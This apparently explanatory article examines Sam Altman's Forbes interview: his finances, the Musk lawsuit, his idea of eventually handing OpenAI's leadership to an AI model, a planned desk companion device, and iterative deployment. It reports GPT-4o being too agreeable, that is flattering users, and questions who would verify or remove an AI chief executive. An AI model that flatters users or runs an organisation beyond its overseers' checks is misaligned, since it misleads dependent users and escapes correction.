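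Altman owns no shares in OpenAI. Forbes put his fortune at $3 billion, all of it from more than 400 other investments. He told Nieva he had no good answer when people asked why he had no stake, and joked that perhaps he should take one so they would stop asking. Owning no shares does not make him financially disinterested, because he has held shares in companies that do business with OpenAI, including Reddit, which licenses its users' posts to OpenAI.

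Elon Musk helped to fund OpenAI with $38 million and later sued it over its turn towards profit, with a trial due in April 2026. Sam Altman had once regarded him as a personal hero. *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (Agarwal, 2026) quotes Altman's reply in the Forbes interview to Musk's attacks on OpenAI's safety record: "Their own house is on fire on these things consistently." Musk's company xAI was under investigation in several countries over sexualised images of real people made with its chatbot, Grok. But criticising xAI does not answer the lawsuits OpenAI was facing, which accused its models of contributing to suicides and violence.

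Altman found the Trump administration easy to work with on AI and complained that building data centres under President Biden had been "very difficult". But he acknowledged that his aims and Trump's conflicted, because Trump's job "is to make sure America wins", while he saw OpenAI's mission as serving all of humanity.

Altman told Forbes that he eventually wants to hand the running of OpenAI to an AI model. He reasoned that if the company's goal is to build AI that can run companies, OpenAI should be willing to go first: "I would never stand in the way of that." He added that he had mostly accomplished what he wanted to and felt he was "playing for bonus points".

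Altman's argument is consistent, but it addresses only ability. A system might be able to do a chief executive's work long before anyone could verify that it was pursuing the right aims, which is the difficult part. Neither Agarwal nor Stellar Moments records him explaining who would check the AI's decisions or remove it if they were bad. Nieva thought Altman "seemed dead serious", but added that the plan "could also be hubris, which he has certainly shown in the past".

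OpenAI was designing a hardware device with Jony Ive, who led the design of the iPhone. Altman called it a "friendly little companion" that would sit on a desk. He said it could, for example, have watched his office, noticed which objects his eyes lingered on, and suggested which to bring to the Forbes interview. Nieva had commercial doubts. Altman had already backed one AI gadget that flopped, the Humane AI Pin, and Nieva remarked that it is "really hard" to get consumers to use such things. Altman's example also raises a privacy question, because the device would have to record where its owner looks all day.

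Altman said in the interviews that people could use AI to make biological weapons, that users could form unhealthy attachments to chatbots, and that AI could displace workers. His answer to all three risks was what OpenAI calls iterative deployment. The company releases each advance gradually, watches how people use it, and corrects what goes wrong, so that society has time to adapt. The argument for this is that nobody can foresee every use of a new technology in a laboratory, and that several small surprises are safer than one large one.

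Nieva was blunter, saying that instead of thinking about the effects in advance, OpenAI would "just sort of see how people react to it". That is a little unfair, since OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, but it does identify the weakness of the approach. The dispute over GPT-4o, which involved users' attachment to the model, is an example. OpenAI released the model, saw that it was too agreeable, and changed the next one, which did some harm to people who had come to depend on GPT-4o. Job losses may also come slowly enough for governments to respond, but a single release of a biological weapon could kill a great many people before OpenAI had anything to correct.
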